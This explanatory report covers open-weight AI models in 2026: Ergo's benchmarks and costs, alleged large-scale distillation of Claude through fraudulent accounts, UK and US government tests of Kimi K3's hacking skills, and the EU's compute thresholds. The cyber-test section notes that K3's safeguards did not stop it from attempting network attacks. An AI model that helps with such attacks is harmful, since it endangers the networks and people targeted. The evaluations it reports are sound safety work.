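On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters that it had developed itself. The release gives smaller developers an American model to build on. Amazon (2026) published results on public benchmarks and on private programming tasks drawn from its own businesses and kept out of the training data.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Inkling 2 Small | Claude Opus 5.5 |
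|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's programming tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 51.3 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 67.3 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 12.9 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 2.9 | 61.2 |

Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro both scored higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, but Opus 5.5 solved about three times as many of Amazon's very long tasks as Ergo did. A buyer who looked only at DeepSWE would miss this gap and conclude that open models had caught up.

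Ergo averaged $1.41 for each of Amazon's programming tasks, about a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The saving shrinks once someone has to deal with failures. Suppose a team gives each task to a model once and an engineer fixes every failure at a cost of *F* dollars. The expected cost per task is

Ergo: 1.41 + 0.346 × F

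Opus 5.5: 14.10 + 0.147 × F

The two are equal when *F* is about $64. If an average failure takes an engineer an hour or more to find and fix, the closed model may well be cheaper. Ergo has the advantage when failures are easy to detect and cheap to fix, or when a second attempt usually succeeds.

### What these firms had that a hobbyist lacks

Cursor's version of post-training costs tens of millions of dollars, which a hobbyist who can pay $426 for a fine-tuning job cannot afford. Cursor could raise that much money, and SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. Thinking Machines works with Nvidia and trained Inkling on some of Nvidia's newest hardware.

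Cursor also knew from its customers what programmers ask for. It chose training tasks to match the most common uses of its product, and a test copy of its own servers handled the model's requests during training. A hobbyist could download Kimi K2.5 but wouldn't have that knowledge or Cursor's product to train it in. Building the training environments was also a large project, since each of Cursor's computing clusters could manage hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once.

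Cursor's training depended on engineers getting small details right. The company ran part of the training in 4-bit arithmetic to save time. When its engineers used a faster, approximate form of division in that part, training failed after roughly a hundred steps, although the same shortcut caused no trouble in the 8-bit part. Few people could trace such a fault, and a failure at this scale wastes a lot of computing.

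### Dependence on open weights

These firms depend on other companies continuing to release strong models. Sequoia Capital cites an estimate that Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Sequoia invests in technology companies, so it has an interest in cheap access to models. It argues that if Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, existing products would keep working but fall behind. Cursor could keep training Kimi K2.5, as it did for Composer 2.5, but its rivals would start from newer models.

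The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, warns that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, and that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The two committees are campaigning for American alternatives, and the supply of Chinese models had not stopped when they wrote. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights on 4 November. Amazon listed Kimi K3.1 Pro among open-weight models in December.

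American policy could also cut off the supply of Chinese models. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that a new US rule on remote access to chips forced Moonshot to cancel a $150 million rental of Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Cursor's owner, Anysphere, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. It has not named a replacement, though it now works with SpaceX on the Grok models.

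The food delivery company DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash and Airbnb had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with any of them, so no contract obliged a developer to supply the next version.

The committees found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. Ergo appeared 11 days later and partly fills this gap. Amazon sells access to it for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. In Amazon's own programming test, Ergo cost slightly less per task than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Kimi scored higher on eight of the nine public benchmarks that Amazon reported.

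Ergo's licence lets companies run, modify and redistribute the model for free, but a company that offers it to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Thinking Machines planned to release Inkling 2 Small under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Access to teacher models, whose answers are used to train other models, is more restricted than access to base models. Thinking Machines could fine-tune on Kimi's answers, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors. Sequoia Capital proposes that American labs sell training rights to approved companies, perhaps for older models. The labs may see little reason to agree, since they would be helping competitors. Without such a market, American developers can legally train on the answers of Chinese models that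 may themselves have been trained on the answers of American ones. US officials allege that Moonshot did this with Claude.

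## Kimi K3 and the dispute over training on Claude's outputs

Moonshot, the Chinese company whose models Cursor and Thinking Machines used, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 scored within five points of Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest closed models of the time, on a broad capability index. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, and six days after the launch the White House's science adviser accused the company of copying Fable. Depending on how much of K3's performance came from copied answers, the model may show that a company can get close to the frontier by training on a rival's outputs, or it may mainly reflect Moonshot's own research and computing power.

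### Five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American policy group SCSP, puts K3 at 158 points and Fable 5 at 163 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several of them, and a model earns more points for doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 scores 141, according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2* page.

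To convert an index value into an expected score on a particular benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the results. A curve of this kind has the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(E − d)))

Here *E* is the model's index value, *d* is the value at which a model would score 50%, and *a* sets how steep the curve is. The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks with *d* = 160. It includes Claude Fable 5.2, which *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put at 174 points.

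| Invented benchmark | Kimi K3 (158) | Claude Fable 5 (163) | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle curve, *a* = 0.1 | 45% | 57% | 80% |
| Steep curve, *a* = 0.3 | 35% | 71% | 99% |

The same five-point gap between K3 and Fable 5 corresponds to a difference of 12 percentage points on one test and 36 on the other. On a test that is far too easy or too hard for both models, their scores would hardly differ.

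A five-point gap was smaller than usual, but not the smallest on record. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of 8 points, or about four months, between open and closed models. SCSP's chart, which compares Chinese with American models, shows a gap of roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 (when DeepSeek released R1), and 9 in November 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, notes that K3's preliminary score lay exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. He also thinks K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

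Artificial Analysis tested K3 on AA-Briefcase, a private set of office tasks that require spreadsheets, presentations and similar files. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks it second overall with 1,543 points, behind Fable 5 with 1,574. K3 met 51% of the graders' specific requirements, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and about 42% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It matched Fable 5 on quality of analysis but did worse on presentation, scoring 1,471 to Sol's 1,660. If these points work like Arena's, judges would prefer the look of Sol's files about three times in four.

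The imitation models of 2023 had the opposite weakness of looking better than they were, so K3's result on these tasks is hard to explain as polish copied from another model. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, although Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had described it as 40% cheaper.

### How far behind open models are

On 23 October, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once. The company reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Amazon's results also put K3.1 Pro just behind Opus 5.5 on this test.

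Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on its index of ten tests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Opus 5.5 at 58 and three other leading closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, at 53. But K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with a median of 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page. By 4 December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave it only 46–47 points, 11–12 behind the leaders. The score may have dropped because Artificial Analysis revised the index in between. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 by then.

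Other evaluators measure the gap in months, counting from the release of a closed model to the release of an open model that matches it.

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated overall capability, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills, in results quoted by Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*.
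- Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a hacking version of Epoch AI's index.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared overall scores from 2024 to 2026.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| AISI, 70 narrow hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | 4.3 months |
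| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | several | 4.4 months |
| Overall scores (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Overall scores (Raschka) | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

Mozilla's figure comes from data collected by the evaluation group METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The length of tasks that closed models can finish doubles every 5.5 months, so open models' lag of 4.4 months means closed models can finish tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can.

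The estimates all fall between three and eight months, and they differ partly because they use different tests. They also slightly understate how far open models are behind. A lag measured on the day an open model comes out grows until the next open model is released, and all these comparisons leave out models that the leading companies have not released.

### Government tests of K3's hacking skills

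UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 within a week of its launch. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
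|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, flaws that gave full control | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The average for the US models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 beat every earlier open-weight model on both tests, but it trailed the leaders by far more than a five-point gap on a general index would suggest. K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models did so six and seven times.

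The evaluators called the results preliminary, and their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the safeguards on the US models, which customers cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The difference between the models may therefore be smaller than measured for someone who wants help with a real attack.

Earlier in 2026, AISI had found that open models were catching up in this field. They were 4–7 months behind, compared with 6–10 months in 2025. But AISI warned that this trend did not predict whether open models could repeat the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. K3's results suggest that they had not done so by July.

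### Moonshot's own contribution

K3 is not a product of cheap post-training in the way that Alpaca and s1 were. Moonshot pretrains its own models, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes K3 as one of the largest open-weight models ever released, with 2.8 trillion parameters. EconoTimes reports that 104 billion of them are active for each token. If Moonshot used as much text as it did for Kimi K2.5, about 30.5 trillion tokens, pretraining took

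6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (30.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At the A100 rate used for the earlier cases, that would cost about $64 million. The amount of text is a guess, but the scale of the cost is right. Moonshot's cancelled chip rental in Indonesia shows that it could afford more.

Moonshot also does original research. Most language models pass information from one layer to the next by addition. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes Moonshot's alternative, Attention Residuals, which lets each layer draw selectively on earlier ones. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with the version used in K3 needed 20% less training compute to match a standard model. Training on Claude's answers could not have produced this saving, because it comes from the network's design rather than the training data.

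### The accusations

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026, when *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence", based on technical records and, in some cases, information from other firms. In June, according to SCSP, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts.

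| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, programming, data analysis, computer use, images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming and tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, with an average of 640,000 exchanges a day. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

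Anthropic accepts distillation in general and, like other frontier labs, uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. It says these companies broke its terms and its ban on use from China. It also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. The counts are Anthropic's own, and SCSP notes that nobody has verified them independently. Anthropic competes with all four companies and campaigns for the chip export controls that it says the practice undermines. These interests don't justify dismissing the counts, but they are a reason to consider them separately from Anthropic's larger claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

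The US government took up the issue after K3's launch. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July and spoke of finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Fable, as Fedasiuk recounts in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

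Reuters then looked for evidence in more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its findings appear in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

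These documents show that the practice is common and that researchers describe it openly. They provide less evidence about the secret campaigns that Anthropic alleges, because using 5,000 answers in a university paper differs from sending millions of requests through false accounts. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

### The Chinese replies

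American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no commitments. Chinese government documents encourage companies to use distillation, mainly to bring cheap AI into factories, but do not tell them to copy American models.

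The same official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies disagreed and told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Alibaba and the university did not respond to Reuters' questions.

The blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, offers a different explanation for the practice. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay experts to write training data, and one team said the local suppliers it had tried were poor. Independent companies such as Moonshot therefore turned to Claude, while labs inside large groups such as Alibaba could use their parent companies' data. Anthropic's June accusation counts against the claim about large groups, since the largest campaign Anthropic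 has reported is the one it links to Alibaba.

### How much text the exchanges contain

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated how much training data Anthropic's February figures represent. He assumed 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange and put the total for Moonshot and MiniMax's 16.4 million exchanges at 150–400 billion tokens. Multiplying the exchanges by his assumed token counts gives a similar range, about 160–410 billion. Epoch AI's figure for MiniMax alone is about 100 billion.

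Either amount is large for fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 4.3 billion tokens, and the Olmo 3 team's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion. Lambert agrees that this much data "could meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and probably the work of a small team. He may be dismissing them too quickly, given how much s1 gained from 1,000 examples.

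Moonshot's share would be 34–85 billion tokens. Training K3 once on 85 billion tokens would take about 5.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of the pretraining compute estimated above. InstructGPT showed that such a small share of compute can still change a model a great deal. But nobody outside these companies knows how many of the answers they kept or which models they trained on them.

### A several-fold gain and a tenfold gap

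Epoch AI approached the question from the other side in April 2026 and asked what a company with little computing power needs to keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A company with a tenth of the compute can match the leader only if it uses each unit ten times as well:

effective compute = actual compute × efficiency

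Epoch AI looked for methods that could help a poorer company catch up by benefiting it more than its richer rivals, and rejected two candidates. The first was better algorithms, which come at least as often from rich companies, since these can afford more experiments and pay young researchers roughly twice what DeepSeek does. The second was copying published or rumoured ideas. Copying saves some research, and one academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But leading companies can copy ideas too, and a follower that knows exactly what to do still needs perhaps three months to train its model, while the leader keeps improving.

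Distillation was the strongest candidate, because the leader cannot gain in the same way from a weaker rival. Besides the results for DeepSeek's distilled models, Epoch AI points to Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training pipeline included much besides distillation, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's small models are another clue, since voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does noticeably worse on some other tests.

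Epoch AI bases its weak guess of a few-fold saving in compute on these clues. If a company had a tenth of the leader's compute, a threefold gain would give it 30% of the leader's effective compute, and a fivefold gain would give it 50%. By this estimate, distillation would help a lot but not close the gap. The evidence comes mostly from small models distilled from larger ones, so the saving for a model of K3's size could be quite different.

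### The case that the effect is oversold

Lambert and Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, think even this gives copied answers too much weight. They mainly argue that reinforcement learning has to use the model's own attempts, so copied answers help only at the start, by getting the model to succeed sometimes. Millidge argues that the large gains after that come from the company's own training.

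Millidge adds that a company without access to Claude could still get started. It could let its model make many attempts at each problem, fine-tune it on the best ones and repeat. This would take more computing but require no outside data. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is an imperfect precedent because its pretraining data included some of OpenAI's answers. Microsoft reports having trained a recent model without other models' reasoning, but Millidge doubts that Microsoft could remove every trace of such reasoning from its web data.

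Millidge also rejects the idea that Chinese companies are doing something fundamentally different from American ones. He says American labs learn from people, by paying firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for experts' written solutions, while Chinese labs learn more cheaply from models. If those models became unavailable, he argues, China would have enough experts to write the data. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, as Millidge acknowledges, so he has an interest in the practice being acceptable.

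Lambert returned to the subject after K3's launch in *How distillation is used today*, which explains that a fine-tuning set of about a million prompts is only the start of a long process of filtering, retraining and reinforcement learning. He thinks copied answers help most when a company enters a new field, such as advanced physics, where American models are far ahead. He points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, as the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams found, so a developer may do just as well with an open-weight teacher.

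He doubts Kratsios's charge in particular because Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in mid-July, which left too little time for Fable's answers to pass through fine-tuning and the stages after it. This is a strong objection for K3, but it doesn't apply to K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October after another large round of post-training, or to the possibility that K3 was trained on the outputs of earlier versions of Claude.

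### The case that it is decisive

The argument for a larger effect is that a rival's model can supply tasks and grades for reinforcement learning, as well as answers. The model being trained only has to make its own attempts at the tasks. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade work against detailed criteria, which is what a reward model does. It also says that companies can use Claude to write tens of thousands of training tasks.

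This objection is more serious because Millidge himself names the variety of training tasks and errors in grading as the real bottlenecks in reinforcement learning, and Claude would be supplying both the tasks and the grading. Lambert answers that using the strongest models as graders throughout a run would be too expensive and would not help much. He believes the samples Anthropic saw were too few for more than a small experiment. His explanation fits DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges better than Alibaba's 28.8 million.

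Supporters of this view also have to explain why Chinese models improved at a steady rate. If distillation were the main cause, K3 might have risen above the earlier trend once the large campaigns were under way, but it did not. However, that trend may already include years of distillation from American models. SCSP, which is alarmed by distillation, concedes that no one can separate copied gains from independent ones using benchmark scores alone.

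Fedasiuk supports sanctions on companies that commit fraud but argues that ending distillation would only slow Chinese progress, because R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning and Moonshot developed its own method for running many agents together. The evidence so far supports a similar view. Copied data probably saved these companies time and money in programming and tool use, the areas where they collected most of it, but K3 also needed a very large pretraining run and reinforcement learning that exchanges with Claude could not replace.

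### Evidence that would settle it

The best test would be for Moonshot to fine-tune two copies of K3's base model, one on Claude's answers and one on its own or another open model's, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. If the first copy's lead shrank during that training, Lambert and Millidge would be right. If it lasted, fine-tuning data would matter more than they think. Moonshot has no reason to publish such a result, but outside researchers could run a smaller version of this experiment with open-weight teachers of different strengths.

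Another test is whether a model improves most at the skills its developer collected data on. Moonshot's targets included programming and tool use, where K3 is strong. K3's weakness at writing exploits would also fit distillation, which The Decoder's headline suggests as a possible explanation. The public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for exploits, so their answers would be poor training data for hacking. But Moonshot may have trained less on these tasks, or the tasks may require more capability than K3 has. Finding the same strengths and weaknesses in a model from a company that has never used Claude's answers would help to decide between these explanations.

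Cutting off access would also help show whether distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress. If it is, the lag should keep growing after access ends. Interconnected predicts a temporary setback, because paying people to write data is much easier than making advanced chips, and expects the independent companies to suffer most. The result would be hard to interpret, since Washington announced further limits on chip sales in November 2026 and a chip shortage would also lengthen the lag. Comparing companies that relied on Claude with companies that did not could separate the two causes, because both groups face the same limits on chips.

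### What the leading companies keep

Distillation does least to reduce the advantage of having more computing power. More computing power lets a company run more experiments and find more improvements, some of which help only in very large models. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and a weaker chip industry hold back their Chinese rivals. Epoch AI therefore thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said it may be "actually widening".

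Lambert notes that frontier labs also use models they do not sell, which competitors cannot access, to write training data for the ones they release. Labs could go further and offer their best models only to selected customers, but they would lose sales, and Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling API access to its models.

Hiding the reasoning protects them in a similar way. Google, probably fearing distillation, stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning after researchers such as the s1 team had built on it. Lambert believes answers are very hard to train on without the reasoning behind them. The protection may be incomplete, because Anthropic reports that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

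The newest advantage is AI that speeds up AI research. A company with the best models and the most chips can have more copies of those models working on its experiments. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the effect noticeable at most, but expected it to become much larger within a few years. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. Because K3's weights are open, a follower can use it for research too, though with fewer chips and a model that is some months behind.

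*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why cheaper training need not let followers catch up. Greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and it also lets every developer get more from its existing budget. The paper calls these the access effect and the performance effect. The leaders have the largest budgets, so they reach new capabilities first even as the old ones spread.

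The table shows both effects for three invented developers when training becomes ten times as efficient.

| Developer | Compute | Effective compute before | Effective compute after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Follower | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Leader | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The follower reaches the leader's former level, but the leader is still ten times ahead. Distillation narrows the gap because it helps the follower more than the leader. A further threefold gain from distillation would raise the follower from 100 units to 300, compared with the leader's 1,000. That gain also depends on the leader continuing to produce better teacher models.

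Which effect matters more depends on the task. For everyday writing, a follower's model may already be good enough for most people, so the leader's extra performance matters little to them. A lead still matters where people compete, as in attacking and defending computer networks. The government tests of K3 show both effects. K3 sometimes took over a simulated company network, and anyone with enough hardware could run it once its weights were public, but the leading closed models succeeded far more reliably.

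## The European Union's one-third rule for modified models

Moonshot published K3's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can train the model further. If another company does this and offers the result in Europe, the European Union's 2024 AI Act does not specify which of the two companies is responsible for it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said in July 2025 that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if its own training used more than a third as much compute as the original model's.

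### Why lawmakers count compute

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems by what people use them for. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, ChatGPT and similar models appeared while lawmakers were negotiating. These models have no single purpose to assess, so lawmakers added separate rules for them and used training compute to decide which models the rules cover.

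*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes the case for using training compute to decide which models to regulate. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, which can also do more harm. Developers can estimate the compute before training starts, but they can't test a model until it exists. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

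Compute use is also hard to fake. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that companies renting out chips could confirm how much compute a developer used without seeing its trade secrets. A leaderboard score is easier to influence, as Meta showed with its experimental Maverick.

Both works treat compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Compute does not measure risk directly, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. Erben and colleagues add that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, because models now also improve by reasoning longer before they answer and by training on text generated by other models.

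### The two thresholds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for identifying general-purpose models. The Act itself mentions only models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, would count, but a model that can only transcribe speech would not, even at 10²⁴ FLOP.

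The Commission's draft had suggested 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its example models below 10²³ FLOP were unrepresentative, because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research.

The Act sets the higher threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $33 million at the A100 rate used for the earlier cases. Above this threshold, the law presumes that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Developers can contest the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results, but not by arguing that their safeguards make the model safe.

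| Threshold | Classification | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | General-purpose model | Document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | General-purpose model with systemic risk | All of the above, and notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it against theft |

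Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act places these duties on a model's "provider", the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market. It does not specify when a downstream modifier, a company that further trains another company's model, becomes a provider too. In its guidelines, the Commission starts from a principle: the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It then offers a practical test:

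compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

Training compute is usually estimated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The number of parameters is the same for the original training and the modification, so for ordinary training the test compares amounts of text. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier becomes a provider after training on about 5 trillion more. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed limit would have treated the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

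The rule applies only to developers who modify someone else's model. In the Commission's view, Moonshot was still working on its own model when it trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, so its existing duties continued.

A modifier that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model should try to estimate it, for example from the numbers of parameters and tokens. If it cannot, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

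A modifier that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model was already in the systemic-risk class, the law presumes that the modified model is too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission, test the model and manage its risks. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change those risks.

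The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Three modifications

The DPO run worked out earlier used 1.92 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a model that took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain. The limit for that model is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so a developer could repeat the run 12,500 times before reaching it.

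Xiaomi's reinforcement learning on MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a much larger example. The rule doesn't apply to Xiaomi, because it made the original model. If an outside company had done the same training for the same $2.6 million, the money would have bought between 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP (on A100 chips at $1.50 an hour, running at 5% of peak speed) and 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP (on H100s at $2 an hour, running at 20%). Both figures are well below a third of the original model's estimated training compute of 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

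By contrast, Cursor's Composer 2 appears to exceed the limit. Cursor's vice president said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the model's total compute. If so, Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5's training, or nine times the limit. Composer 2 would stay within the limit only if Kimi K2.5's share were at least 75%.

The table gives a range for Composer because it is unclear which compute counts. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters, which may exclude the compute used to generate text during reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, so excluding generation would lower Cursor's figures by up to a quarter if Cursor trained on every attempt.

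| Modification | Original model, FLOP | One-third limit, FLOP | Modification, FLOP | Share of original | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003% | No |
| Reinforcement learning on Xiaomi's scale | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.0–9.3 × 10²³ | 1–12% | No |
| Composer 2 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.3–1.8 × 10²⁵ | 225–300% | Yes |
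| Composer 2.5 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5–3.3 × 10²⁵ | 425–570% | Yes |

The fallback values lead to the same results, because the DPO run is far below both and the Composer runs are above both. An outside company repeating Xiaomi's training would not need the fallback values, because it could estimate the original model's compute from published figures.

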